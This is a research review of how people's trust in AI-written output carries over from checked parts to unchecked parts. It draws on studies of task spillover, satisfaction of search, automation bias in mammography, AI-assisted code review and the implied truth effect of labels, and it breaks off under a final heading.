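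Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's belief. To gather enough cases where beliefs did change, the researchers had to train a small language model to predict which pairs would have an effect, then show people more of those. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, the trained model picked the pair that changed beliefs about 81% of the time. People's inferences therefore follow shared patterns and are closer to component-specific trust than the gauge experiments suggest.

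However, trust should carry further in a spot check of a brief than it did for these participants. The claims in a brief share a subject, a style and an author, so they resemble each other far more than a law question resembles a logic puzzle. Five confirmed claims are also more evidence than the single answer these participants saw.

Some of the inferences people did make were too optimistic. People who saw Llama-2 correctly work out a quantity in economics became more confident that it would get a plain arithmetic problem right, but it failed. It also correctly tracked the positions of players in a football match, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. The similarity between tasks misled people here, though it is a reasonable guide to how an economist or a football fan will perform.

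Vafa and colleagues also scored eight models on how well their answers matched people's expectations, as predicted by the trained model. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 did best. When the scoring was set for someone who would use a model only if 99% sure of its answer, GPT-4 did worst, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for Alpaca, a far weaker system. The gap is small and all of these models are now old. The same could still happen with newer ones, because when a system is usually right, people also expect it to be right in the places where it fails.

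### One assistant, three tasks

Biswas and colleagues measured how people's beliefs about the same AI assistant carried over between three tasks: spotting grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The 240 participants, all US adults, were given ten questions per task and chose whether to answer each one themselves or let the AI answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and they balanced the order of the tasks across participants. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

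When people ended one task with a belief 10 points higher, they tended to start the next with a belief roughly 3 points higher (coefficient 0.296, standard error 0.043). The estimate from a simpler model was 4.3 points. With the previous belief held constant, people's starting beliefs for the three tasks were within 3 points of one another, though the AI's accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%.

That link may not be causal, because people who are more optimistic about AI in general will give higher numbers in every task. In this experiment, each extra point on a five-point scale of general readiness to trust automation went with a starting belief 8.4 points higher. When an analysis in the appendix removes stable differences between people by comparing each person only with themselves, the coefficient falls to 0.041, which is not distinguishable from zero. Such estimates tend to be too low when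 there are only two observations per person, so the true figure probably lies between 0.04 and 0.30.

The order of the tasks is better evidence because the researchers controlled it. If experience in one task affects belief in the next, people who have just seen the AI get 90% of the picture questions right should start the next task with a higher belief than people who have just seen it get 30% of the grammar questions right. The paper's main text reports that the previous task's actual accuracy had no significant effect when it replaced people's stated beliefs. But the appendix shows that this result (a coefficient of 0.018) comes from a model containing both. When the model included accuracy without stated beliefs, accuracy did predict the next starting belief, with a coefficient of 0.088 (standard error 0.023). The 60-point difference in accuracy between the grammar and picture tasks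 therefore corresponds to a difference of about 5 points in the next starting belief. This effect may not be due to accuracy alone, since the 90% task was always the one with pictures.

Biswas and colleagues treat zero carryover as rational, which is too strict a standard. Whether 5 points is too much depends on how closely people could expect accuracy on the two tasks to be related. If they expect accuracy to vary by the same amount on both tasks, with a correlation of r, then a 1-point change in their belief about one task should change their belief about the other by r points.

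For example, if someone starts at 60% and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, they should believe 45% after seeing 3 correct answers out of 10, and 75% after seeing 9 out of 10. Given that 30-point difference, a 5-point difference in the next task would be right if the correlation were about 0.18. Someone who has used AI systems could easily believe the correlation is at least that high. The experiment therefore gives good reason to think trust spills over between tasks, but it does not show that people over-credit.

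Within each task, people updated their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far (0.52) as they should have under Bayes' rule. Noise in the hypothetical answers used to calculate the Bayesian update would make this fraction too low. Still, over-crediting would require people to update too far, and a reviewer who updated this way after finding 5 claims correct would trust the next similar claim too little.

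Beliefs affected whether people let the AI answer, and a belief 10 points higher went with about 20% higher odds that they did. Three points of carried-over belief would correspond to only about 6% higher odds, which suggests that spillover from one unrelated task changes behaviour slightly. The parts of a single brief are more closely related, and a reviewer may accept or reject them all in one decision.

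### Why errors should count for more than successes

When a system is mostly right, an error should change trust more than a success does. The reviewer in the earlier calculation expected 90% accuracy, and that belief had as much weight as ten past cases. One correct claim should raise the expectation to 10/11, or about 91%, and one wrong claim should lower it to 9/11, or about 82%. The fall is nine times the rise. In general, if the expected accuracy is m, the fall is m/(1 − m) times the rise. The two are equal at 50%, and below that a success changes trust more than an error does.

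In the data of Vafa and colleagues, people were more likely to change their belief about one question after seeing a wrong answer to another than after seeing a right one. For random pairs of questions, a model trained on these data put the chance of any change at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Such findings are not in themselves signs of bias. It is reasonable for a right answer to an easy question about colours to raise confidence in an AI system's chemistry only a little, and for a wrong answer to lower it much more, because nearly any system would get the easy question right.

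Distrust can even spread between separate systems. Biswas and colleagues describe experiments by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. In work by Manoli and colleagues, people who saw one AI system behave harmfully thought worse of AI systems in general, and they generalised more about AI than about humans. Such distrust is harder to justify by shared causes of error, although people may not know how little two systems have in common.

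People reacted fairly mildly to errors when money was at stake. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. A risk-neutral person who expected the same success rate to continue would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25.

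Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so they may have expected to fail more often than the tool had in the demonstration. If they expected to write usable instructions 60% of the time, that would explain the $0.27 bid, but they should then have bid $0.15 after seeing five errors. They may have had good reason to lower their bids by less than this, since ten diagrams are a small sample compared with what they already knew about AI. The result suggests that a few visible errors do not always make people abandon a tool.

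Placing the errors on the simplest diagrams rather than the most complex ones made no significant difference to the bids. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more.

The same arithmetic makes over-crediting difficult to detect. If a reviewer starts at 90%, 5 correct claims justify raising trust in each remaining claim by only about 3 points, and trust can rise by at most 10. A reviewer who doubled the proper rise would be only 3 points too high on each claim, an error that ordinary variation in people's ratings could easily hide. Asking reviewers for the chance that all the remaining claims are correct would make the excess much easier to see.

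### The halo effect

Trust can also spread through a general impression. The halo effect is the tendency to let a favourable view of a whole person, company or product influence judgments of its particular qualities. For example, a manager who likes an employee may rate their punctuality too highly. In a spot check, finding 5 correct claims could give the reviewer a good opinion of the whole brief, which could then affect how they judge claim 14.

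This differs from expecting claim 14 to be right before reading it, because the impression can change how the reviewer interprets the evidence. Suppose claim 14 states that a drug prevents heart attacks, but its source reports only that patients who took the drug had fewer of them. A reviewer who distrusts the brief would probably notice the difference. One who admires it may decide that the source supports the claim well enough. They might then count claim 14 as a sixth confirmed claim, even though they accepted it partly because they already thought well of the brief. In that case, opening more sources would not fully correct their trust.

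Auditors face a similar problem because they form an overall view of a client and then examine its accounts in detail. In *The Halo Effect in Business Risk Audits*, O'Donnell and Schultz (2005) found that a favourable overall view made auditors less likely to treat unexpected changes in particular accounts as a sign of risk. These auditors were trained to look for misstatements, so expertise alone may not protect a reviewer.

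High trust may also make people more prone to the halo effect. *The Dark Side of Institutional Trust* cites research linking high trust to this effect, as well as to less critical thinking and less questioning of assumptions. If the same holds for trust in AI output, the reviewers who are most reassured by a clean spot check would be the least likely to notice when a source doesn't fully support a claim.

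## Does attention to one part weaken the search of the rest?

Checking some claims leaves a reviewer less time and concentration for the others, so they can miss an error in an unchecked claim without having come to trust that claim more. Suppose a reviewer has an hour for 20 claims, and each source takes ten minutes to find and read. Checking five sources leaves 40 seconds for each of the other 15 claims, compared with three minutes per claim if the hour were split evenly. The reviewer may still believe, as they did at the start, that each claim has a 90% chance of being true.

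Most of the research on this effect involves people looking for things in pictures, especially radiologists looking for signs of disease.

### Satisfaction of search

Radiologists who find one abnormality in an image are more likely to miss another. Radiologists have discussed this effect since the 1960s and call it "satisfaction of search", because they assumed that a reader who had found something felt the job was done. Psychologists later reproduced it with students looking for letters on a screen. They prefer the name "subsequent search misses", which doesn't assume a cause. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews the work in both fields and reports that such misses can account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error. Radiologists find the same abnormalities fairly often when nothing else in the image is wrong,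 so faintness alone doesn't explain the misses.

Researchers have proposed three causes, which can operate together. Suppose the reviewer of the brief finds that claim 3 misquotes a figure. They might feel they have done their job and read the rest more quickly, which is early stopping. They might keep looking for misquoted figures and miss a causal claim that its source doesn't support, because finding one kind of error has tuned their search to that kind. Or they might still be working out how much the wrong figure matters when they reach claim 4, which leaves them fewer mental resources for reading it.

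In their review, Adamo and colleagues found the most consistent support for the idea that a target, once found, takes up attention and memory needed to find others. In one experiment, people missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared from the screen after they found it, presumably because they had less to keep in mind. In another, clutter around a target led to more misses only when people had already found another target. Attention also lapses for up to about half a second after a person notices a target. This explains some misses on a crowded screen, but it can hardly matter to a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a source.

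In simulated baggage screening, people missed fewer second items when the two items shared a colour or category, and fewest when they were identical. This supports the idea that finding one item tunes the search towards similar ones. But people still missed some identical items, so tuning cannot be the only cause of the misses.

People can also look directly at something and fail to notice it. In one study of chest X-rays that Adamo and colleagues describe, radiologists had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. With simpler screens of letters, people had looked directly at around half of the targets they missed. So a reviewer who opens all 20 sources could still miss an error in one of them.

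### Stopping too soon

The oldest explanation is that people stop searching too soon after finding one target, but Adamo and colleagues found mixed evidence for it. In 1991, Berbaum and colleagues found that radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one. A later eye-tracking study found that people seldom stopped immediately after their first find. In support of early stopping, a 1995 study found shorter searches when an X-ray had several abnormalities, though its readers had only 30 seconds per image and ran out of time on more than 80% of them. People who searched for less time after finding one target were also more likely to miss the next.

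In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) designed a new test in which participants looked for semi-transparent faces hidden in photographs of forests and jungles. Each of the 36 main scenes came in three otherwise identical versions, with an easy-to-spot face, a hard-to-spot face or both, and each participant saw only one version of a scene. Participants clicked on every face they found, then clicked a button to say they had finished. Their instructions were to average no more than 30 seconds per scene.

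The 60 participants without medical training found the hard face 58.3% of the time when it was alone, but only 48.1% when the scene had an easy one too. They also stopped searching sooner if they had found an easy face. When they missed a hard face that was alone, they gave up after 16.5 seconds. When they found an easy face but missed the hard one, they gave up after 12.8 seconds, not counting the time they took to report the easy face.

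Hollingworth and colleagues measured how long each participant kept searching after finding an easy face in scenes that contained no other face, which ranged from 2.4 to 21.2 seconds. The sooner participants stopped, the more the presence of an easy face tended to reduce their chance of finding a hard one (r = −0.32). This correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the differences between people.

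Hollingworth and colleagues repeated the test with 18 radiologists at a medical congress, whose training gave them no obvious protection. The radiologists took longer over each scene than the other participants, and their rate of finding hard faces fell from 68.5% to 50.0%. This drop was larger than the other participants', but each radiologist saw only six scenes of each main type, so the difference may be due to chance.

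Stopping sooner was partly sensible in this experiment. Of the 36 scenes with an easy face, including some extra scenes, 12 also contained a hard one, compared with 12 of the 24 scenes without an easy face. The chance of a hard face was therefore one in three after finding an easy face and one in two after correctly ruling one out. Hollingworth and colleagues mention that people may have stopped early because few scenes had two faces. Errors in AI-written text, however, tend to cluster, so finding one in a brief makes another more likely, and the reviewer has reason to search harder.

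The older timing studies may have missed early stopping because they measured total time, including time spent on the first find. Hollingworth and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Berbaum and colleagues added an obvious nodule to some chest CT scans, which consist of image slices through the body. Readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with the nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest, but their total time did not change significantly. Similarly, a manager who knew only that a reviewer spent an hour on the brief would not know how little of that time went on the 15 unchecked claims.

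### A bias in the measurements

Some reports of satisfaction of search may result from a faulty calculation. Researchers have commonly compared how often people find a hard target when it is alone with how often they find it after finding an easy one. That comparison leaves out every two-target image in which people found the hard target first, and the hard target was probably easiest to find in those images.

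In *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) describe a hypothetical case in which people find the hard target 65% of the time and the easy target 90% of the time, and finding one has no effect on finding the other.

1. In images with both targets, people find both 0.65 × 0.90 = 58.5% of the time.
2. If they find the easy target first in four-fifths of those cases, they find the easy one and then the hard one in 46.8% of all two-target images.
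3. They find only the easy target in 0.90 × 0.35 = 31.5% of images.
4. Among images where the easy target was the first or only find, they therefore find the hard one 46.8 / (46.8 + 31.5) of the time, which is just under 60%.

This is 5 points below 65%, so the usual calculation would show an effect where none exists. Becker and colleagues instead compare the observed rate with the rate expected if there were no effect, here 60%. When they applied this correction to two of their own experiments, with 26 and 33 students, the apparent effect disappeared. In data that Adamo and colleagues published in 2019, the effect remained clear but its standardised size fell from 1.63 to 0.95.

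The results of Hollingworth and colleagues still hold after the same correction. After finding an easy face first, participants without medical training found the hard one 46.2% of the time, against an expected 55.4%. Radiologists found it 47.4% of the time, against an expected 66.3%. The main comparison, between 58.3% and 48.1%, doesn't need the correction because it counts hard faces whatever order people found them in. The effect therefore seems to be real in some tasks and absent in others. Anyone who studies it in reviewers will need to avoid the same mistake, because counting only the briefs in which reviewers found an obvious error first would make them seem worse at finding subtle ones.

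### When a machine says where to look

Software can also direct attention by marking a part as suspicious. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, asked 163 people to look for a letter T among Ls, behind grey noise that imitated breast tissue. A third of the images contained a T. One group saw no marks. Two other groups saw a red circle around one letter in every image with a T and in half of the images without one. In images with a T, the circle marked it 75% of the time for one group and 25% for the other. Participants did not know these percentages in advance.

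| | T found when the circle marked it | T found when the circle marked an L | All Ts found | Time taken to answer correctly that there was no T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable circles | 89% | 42% | 78% | 3.3 s with a circle |
| Unreliable circles | 84% | 62% | 67% | 4.5 s with a circle |
| No circles | – | – | 63% | 4.4 s |

The reliable circles helped people find more Ts overall but made them more likely to miss the Ts left unmarked. In 100 images containing a T, the circles would mark 75 of the Ts, and people would find about 67 of those, compared with 47 without circles. Of the 25 unmarked Ts, people would find 10 or 11, compared with 16 without circles. Unreliable circles did not cause this drop.

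Of the visual search experiments, this one is most like a spot check that finds nothing wrong. When a reliable circle marked an L, people could look at the marked letter, rule it out and then stop searching the rest too soon. Similarly, a reviewer might open the one source that a checking tool flagged, find that the claim is correct and skim everything else.

However, participants' beliefs probably played a part. Afterwards, Moher and colleagues asked them how likely it was that there was a T elsewhere when the circle marked an L. The average answer was 23% in the group with reliable circles and 37% in the group with unreliable ones. The true figures were 20% and 43%. The paper gives 12.5% and 37.5%, but these are shares of all images with a circle, not just those where the circle marked an L. A T elsewhere was therefore less likely for people with reliable circles, and they seem to have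 known it. Stopping early was a reasonable way for them to save time, but it made them miss more of the unmarked Ts.

An earlier experiment by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) used eye tracking to measure how much of the display people inspected. Moher and colleagues report that people looked at less of it when marks were present, and missed more targets when a mark was on something else. They did not answer noticeably faster, so they seem to have spent about the same time searching a smaller area. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes a separate eye-tracking experiment by Drew and colleagues, in which wrong marks did more harm when targets were rare, as errors are in a brief that is mostly right.

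### Mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas in medical images. Kunar reviews large studies in which older CAD systems did little to improve cancer detection, and suggests that people rely too much on the marks. In laboratory studies, correct marks helped people find more cancers, but when the software failed to mark a cancer, people were more likely to miss it than if they had no software.

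Newer AI systems can help radiologists while narrowing their search. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms with and without AI. With AI, they took about the same time overall, but looked longer at the areas containing cancer (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) and covered less of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%). Their accuracy improved from 0.93 to 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The narrower search did no net harm here, although an average like this can hide worse performance on the cancers that the AI missed.

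Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, looked separately at cancers that the AI failed to mark. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then again with it six weeks later. The researchers had deliberately included 14 of these cancers. The typical reader caught 71% of them without AI and only 39% with it.

Reduced looking can explain only part of the 32-point fall in detection. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it, a fall of only 6%. The readers may have looked at the same tissue as before but taken the lack of a mark as a sign that it was harmless. Marks do seem to take up time, though. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the same study, reading times rose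 from 25 seconds for images with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more.

People may search less carefully even before any marks appear. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people first looked at an image alone and then saw the software's marks. On the first look, they covered less of the image than people who would get no marks, perhaps because they expected the software to catch whatever they missed. A reviewer who plans to open 5 sources later could skim the brief at first for the same reason.

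The effect also occurs without a bright mark that draws the eye. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the marks with a line of text beside the mammogram, such as "Cancer Present". Their participants, who had no medical training, still relied too much on the software and missed more cancers when it failed. This makes the findings more relevant to a written brief, where a warning would usually be a comment or a label.

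One small study found that AI marks widened the search. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) reports on three radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without boxes drawn around possible tumours. With the boxes, they covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs and took 4.9 seconds longer. But the analysis includes only images in which the box was correct. All three also read the images with boxes first, so practice may have made them faster and less thorough by the time they read them without boxes.

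### When a check finds nothing wrong

In most of these experiments, people found a target or followed a mark, whereas a spot check of a good brief mostly confirms that claims are correct. Confirming a claim is like ruling out an L in the letter task. People rule out Ls constantly as they search, and there is no obvious reason why this should make them worse at finding the T. The letters inside reliable circles were different because they were the most likely to be the T, so ruling one out removed much of the reason to keep searching. If briefs work the same way, a clean check should reduce attention to the unchecked claims most when the reviewer began with the claims that looked most doubtful.

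Reading a brief also differs from searching a picture, because a reviewer can number the claims and tick them off, while people have no clear memory of where they have already looked in an image. Of the three proposed causes, a search tuned to one kind of error requires the reviewer to find such an error first. Mental load is also less of a concern, since a confirmed claim gives the reviewer less to think about than a false one. After a check that finds no errors, the most likely problems are that the reviewer stops early or has too little time left for the rest.

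A reviewer who pays less attention to the unchecked claims can also end up trusting them too much. Suppose each unchecked claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer notices 58.3% of errors in a normal reading but only 48.1% after spending most of their effort elsewhere. These rates come from the forest scenes and are used only as an illustration. If the reviewer notices nothing wrong with a claim, the chance that it is wrong should fall to 4.4% after a normal reading, but only to 5.5% after the weaker one. A reviewer who doesn't realise they were reading less carefully will assume 4.4%. If the claims are independent, they will put the chance that all 15 are correct at 51% when it is really 43%.

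### Code review

Reviewing computer code is closer to reviewing a brief, because people also read a program part by part. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs in which the researchers had planted problems. For some programs, the developers started from a review written by ChatGPT. They kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly commented on the places it had pointed to, whereas developers working alone varied widely in where they commented. Those who started from ChatGPT's review found a larger number of minor problems, but not of serious ones. They were no more confident in their finished reviews, which suggests that attention can shift without a change in belief, but the researchers did not ask how much they trusted the code that ChatGPT's review had not mentioned.

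The developers who had ChatGPT's review did no worse on serious problems either, so their narrower focus caused no measurable harm. The review also saved no time, even when the researchers supplied one that correctly listed every planted problem, because the developers had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

A label alone can change how long people look at a part. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners reading four short files. Some segments were labelled as AI-written, although people had written all the code. Participants looked at the same segments for longer when they were labelled, by up to 60% for the more complex code, but their eye-movement patterns showed no difference in how thoroughly they read. Twenty of the 32 said that they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the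 same criteria. Participants had at most ten minutes per file, so the extra time may have come at the expense of the unlabelled code, but the researchers compared only the labelled segments and did not measure how many faults people found.

In an experiment reported in *First Come First Served* (2022), code reviewers who saw an existing comment about one bug did not overlook bugs of other types. The researchers had expected them to look for more bugs of the same type and miss the others. When the comment pointed out a type of bug that developers seldom look for, it reminded reviewers to look for that type. Similarly, a reviewer who finds that one causal claim in the brief goes further than its source might start checking the other causal claims for the same fault, without becoming worse at spotting a misquoted figure.

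## What do readers infer about parts that carry no mark?

A manager who receives the brief with one of its 20 claims marked "wrong" may not know how many of the others the reviewer checked. The manager might assume the reviewer checked all 20 and found one error, so the other 19 must be fine. Or they might assume the reviewer checked only a handful, which leaves most of the 19 about as doubtful as before. The same uncertainty arises whenever a person or a program marks some parts of an output and leaves the rest unmarked.

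### What the lack of a mark is worth

Suppose each claim has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. A checker that never errs examines a random share c of the claims and marks the wrong ones. A right claim never gets a mark, and a wrong claim escapes one only if the checker didn't examine it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an unmarked claim is right is:

**0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − c))**

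Suppose 90% of an AI's claims are true, and a checker examines some of them at random and marks every false one it finds. The chance that an unmarked claim is true is then 100% if the checker examined every claim, 94.7% if it examined half, and 92.3% if it examined a quarter. A reader who knows that the checker examined a quarter should raise their trust in each unmarked claim by about 2 percentage points, but one who wrongly believes that it examined them all will raise it by 10.

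In a real brief, claims share causes of error, so a mark on one is also evidence against the others. For the reader who starts with Beta(9, 1), one error among 5 randomly chosen claims lowers the expected accuracy of the other 15 from 90% to 13/15, or about 87%. But the 19 unmarked claims also include the 4 that passed a check, which raises the average for an unmarked claim to 17/19, or 89.5%. A manager who knows how many claims the reviewer checked should therefore trust an unmarked claim about as much as they did at the start. If the manager instead assumes that the reviewer checked everything, they will be certain that all 19 are right, although the chance of that is 22%.

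### The implied truth effect

Research on this inference began with social media, where fact-checkers can examine only a small part of what people post. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, proposed that putting warnings on some false headlines makes people believe headlines without warnings more, including false ones that nobody has checked. In their Bayesian model, a reader has a starting belief about a headline and guesses at how likely fact-checkers were to examine it and how often they make mistakes. Whatever these values are, the absence of a warning increases the reader's belief in the headline.

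"The Implied Truth Effect" (Pennycook et al., 2020) describes a first experiment in which 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings. The other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on 6 of the 12 false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines with the warning got an average rating of 0.187, compared with 0.220 for false headlines in the group without warnings. Ratings of unmarked headlines were slightly higher in the group that saw warnings, at 0.229 compared with 0.220 for false headlines and 0.542 compared with 0.530 for true ones. The effect on unmarked headlines was about a third as large as the effect on marked ones, and both were small.

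In the second experiment, which used more noticeable marks, 1,568 people were asked which headlines they would consider sharing. Everyone saw 16 false and 16 true headlines and was told that fact-checkers had examined 75% of them. One group saw no stamps, another saw "FALSE" stamped on 12 of the false headlines, and a third saw those stamps plus "TRUE" on 12 of the true headlines.

| Would consider sharing | No stamps | FALSE stamps only | FALSE and TRUE stamps |
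|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines stamped FALSE | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headlines with no stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headlines with no stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True headlines stamped TRUE | – | – | 46.0% |

Adding the TRUE stamps slightly reversed the implied truth effect. It also reduced the share of participants who said that the unstamped headlines had been checked and verified, from 38.3% with FALSE stamps only to 16.0% with both stamps.

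Much of the extra trust in the group with only FALSE stamps was reasonable. The stamps marked 12 false headlines, so 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines, or 80%, were true, compared with half of the full set. The formula gives the same 80% for a reader who starts at 50% and knows that fact-checkers examined three-quarters of the headlines. The harm is that readers also gave the extra trust to the four unstamped headlines that were false. The 16.0% in the third group made a clearer mistake, because the instructions had told them that a verified headline would carry a stamp.

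The reversal is harder to justify, because a missing stamp gave no information about whether a headline was true. In the third group, four of the unstamped headlines were true and four were false, yet people became less willing to share them. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that people weigh things besides accuracy when deciding what to share, such as how it will look to their friends, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

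Warnings could increase belief in false headlines overall if fact-checkers catch fewer than about a third of them, according to Pennycook and colleagues. The threshold calculated from their averages for false headlines is 21% in the first experiment and 32% in the second. These figures are based on the assumption that the effect on each unmarked headline stays the same when fewer headlines carry warnings, but under the formula it would shrink.

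### Attempts to find it again

Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, ran a similar experiment and found no statistically clear effect on unmarked headlines. About 2,500 participants saw six false headlines and three true ones, and some saw "Disputed" or "Rated false" under four of the false ones. On a scale from 1 to 4, ratings of the other two false headlines rose by 0.02 points with "Disputed" tags and 0.04 with "Rated false" tags. An early version of the work by Pennycook and colleagues had reported a rise of 0.03. Clayton and colleagues note that their experiment was not precise enough to detect an effect of that size, so the result is compatible with both the implied truth effect and no effect.

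They also tested a general warning about misleading articles, shown before any headlines. It lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.08 points and ratings of true ones by 0.12 points. A line at the top of the brief saying that AI can make mistakes might likewise reduce trust in correct claims as much as in wrong ones.

More recent experiments tested labels on AI-generated images instead of fact-checkers' warnings. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 Instagram users in Germany six posts with real photographs and six with images made or altered with AI. For two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened. Labels lowered the ratings of labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised those of unlabelled images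 by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

Real photographs seem to have gained more from this than unlabelled AI images did, with a rise of 0.024 compared with 0.011, and only the rise for photographs was statistically clear. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two could easily be chance. In two survey experiments with 11,044 respondents in total, a larger project, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, also found that labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

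There is far more evidence about marked items than about unmarked ones. For example, *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations. All the posts it tested were misleading and used AI images, so it could not show how the label affects belief in genuine content nearby.

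The size of the effect on unmarked items is easier to judge when compared with how much trust those items deserved. Only false or AI-generated items carried marks in these experiments, so the unmarked items deserved more trust, on average, than the full set.

| Experiment | True or real, all items | True or real, unmarked items | Change in ratings of unmarked items (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, first experiment | 50% | 67% | +0.011 |
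| Clayton and colleagues | 33% | 60% | +0.007 and +0.013, false headlines only, neither clearly above zero |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | 50% | 67% | +0.019 |

Ratings on these scales are not probabilities, and participants did not know the proportions, so the columns are not directly comparable. Still, someone who knew how the marks worked should have trusted unmarked items much more, and people's ratings barely changed. The experiments show that marks can raise trust in false items left unmarked, but not that people place too much trust in unmarked items as a whole.

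### Labels that had nothing to do with truth

Better evidence of over-crediting comes from *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026), which asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union whether they believed the claims in 24 social media posts. Half of the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, with six true and six false claims in each half. One group saw no labels, another saw every AI image labelled "AI-Generated", and a third saw labelling that was wrong for a third of the images. In both groups that saw labels, unlabelled posts were exactly as likely to be true as labelled ones, so the lack of a label carried no information about whether a claim was true.

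People nevertheless treated the label as a sign of falsehood. When labels were present, they were better at rejecting false claims with AI images, but less willing to believe true claims with AI images. They also more often believed false claims with human-made images (p = 0.002). The paper's statistical model implies that for a typical post of this last kind, the share of people who correctly rejected the claim fell from about 72% to 69%. This loss is about as large as the gain on false claims with AI images. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

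Participants could not see that truth and labels were unrelated, and someone who has mostly seen AI images in hoaxes might reasonably expect them to be related. But if a reader of the brief makes the same kind of inference, a mark about one property of a claim can change their trust in another. For example, if a tool flags claims whose links no longer work, a reader might take the unflagged claims to be accurate.

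It is still unclear why belief in the false claims rose. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may have expected the platform to label everything false, which would be an implied truth effect combined with a misreading of the label. Or the labels may have drawn people's concern towards AI images and away from older kinds of deception, such as a real photograph with a false caption. That would be closer to how marks on medical images narrow the viewer's search. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that earlier work on AI labels for text headlines found no such spillover.

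Doubts about a marking system may not stop people from relying on it. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67.3% said afterwards that they had noticed AI images without a label, though every AI image had one. The question was leading, but the answers suggest that many people suspected gaps in the labelling while the group as a whole still relied on it.

### Highlights inside AI-written text

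In AI-written text, the marks often come from software that estimates how likely each phrase is to be right. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested five ways of using such estimates on 148 people, who read AI-written answers and then answered questions. Suppose the move to Paris is doubtful in the sentence "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950". The answer could appear unchanged, with the doubtful part highlighted, or with the reliable part highlighted. The doubtful part could also be replaced with "[..]" or with the vaguer "moving to another country in the 1950s".

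In Do and Geyer's experiment, people trusted the AI more when the doubtful parts were removed or blurred than they did with the other displays, and they thought the answers were just as good. Part of that extra trust was deserved. Human annotators made the estimates, and the researchers corrected the blurred versions by hand, so those answers contained fewer errors. An automatic estimate would miss some errors, and readers might extend the same trust to the errors that remained. However, Do and Geyer measured trust in the AI, not belief in each remaining sentence.

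Do and Geyer describe an experiment in which Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted the parts of an output that users would probably need to edit. Some participants wondered why the AI was highlighting its own mistakes and thought it should not show them at all.

Many automatic estimates rely on the model's own uncertainty, because models tend to be less certain of the words in false statements. But models can also state falsehoods with full confidence, and those errors are the least likely to be highlighted. Suppose 90% of the claims in a brief are right, 5% are hesitant errors and 5% are confident errors. A tool highlights 90% of the hesitant errors, 10% of the confident ones and 10% of the right claims. Among claims without a highlight, the chance of any error falls from 10% to 5.8%. But the chance of a confident error rises slightly, from 5% to 5.2%, because the tool highlights a smaller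 share of confident errors than of all other claims combined. Readers are therefore right to find the lack of a highlight reassuring about errors overall, but not about confident errors.

### Three ways to mark the brief

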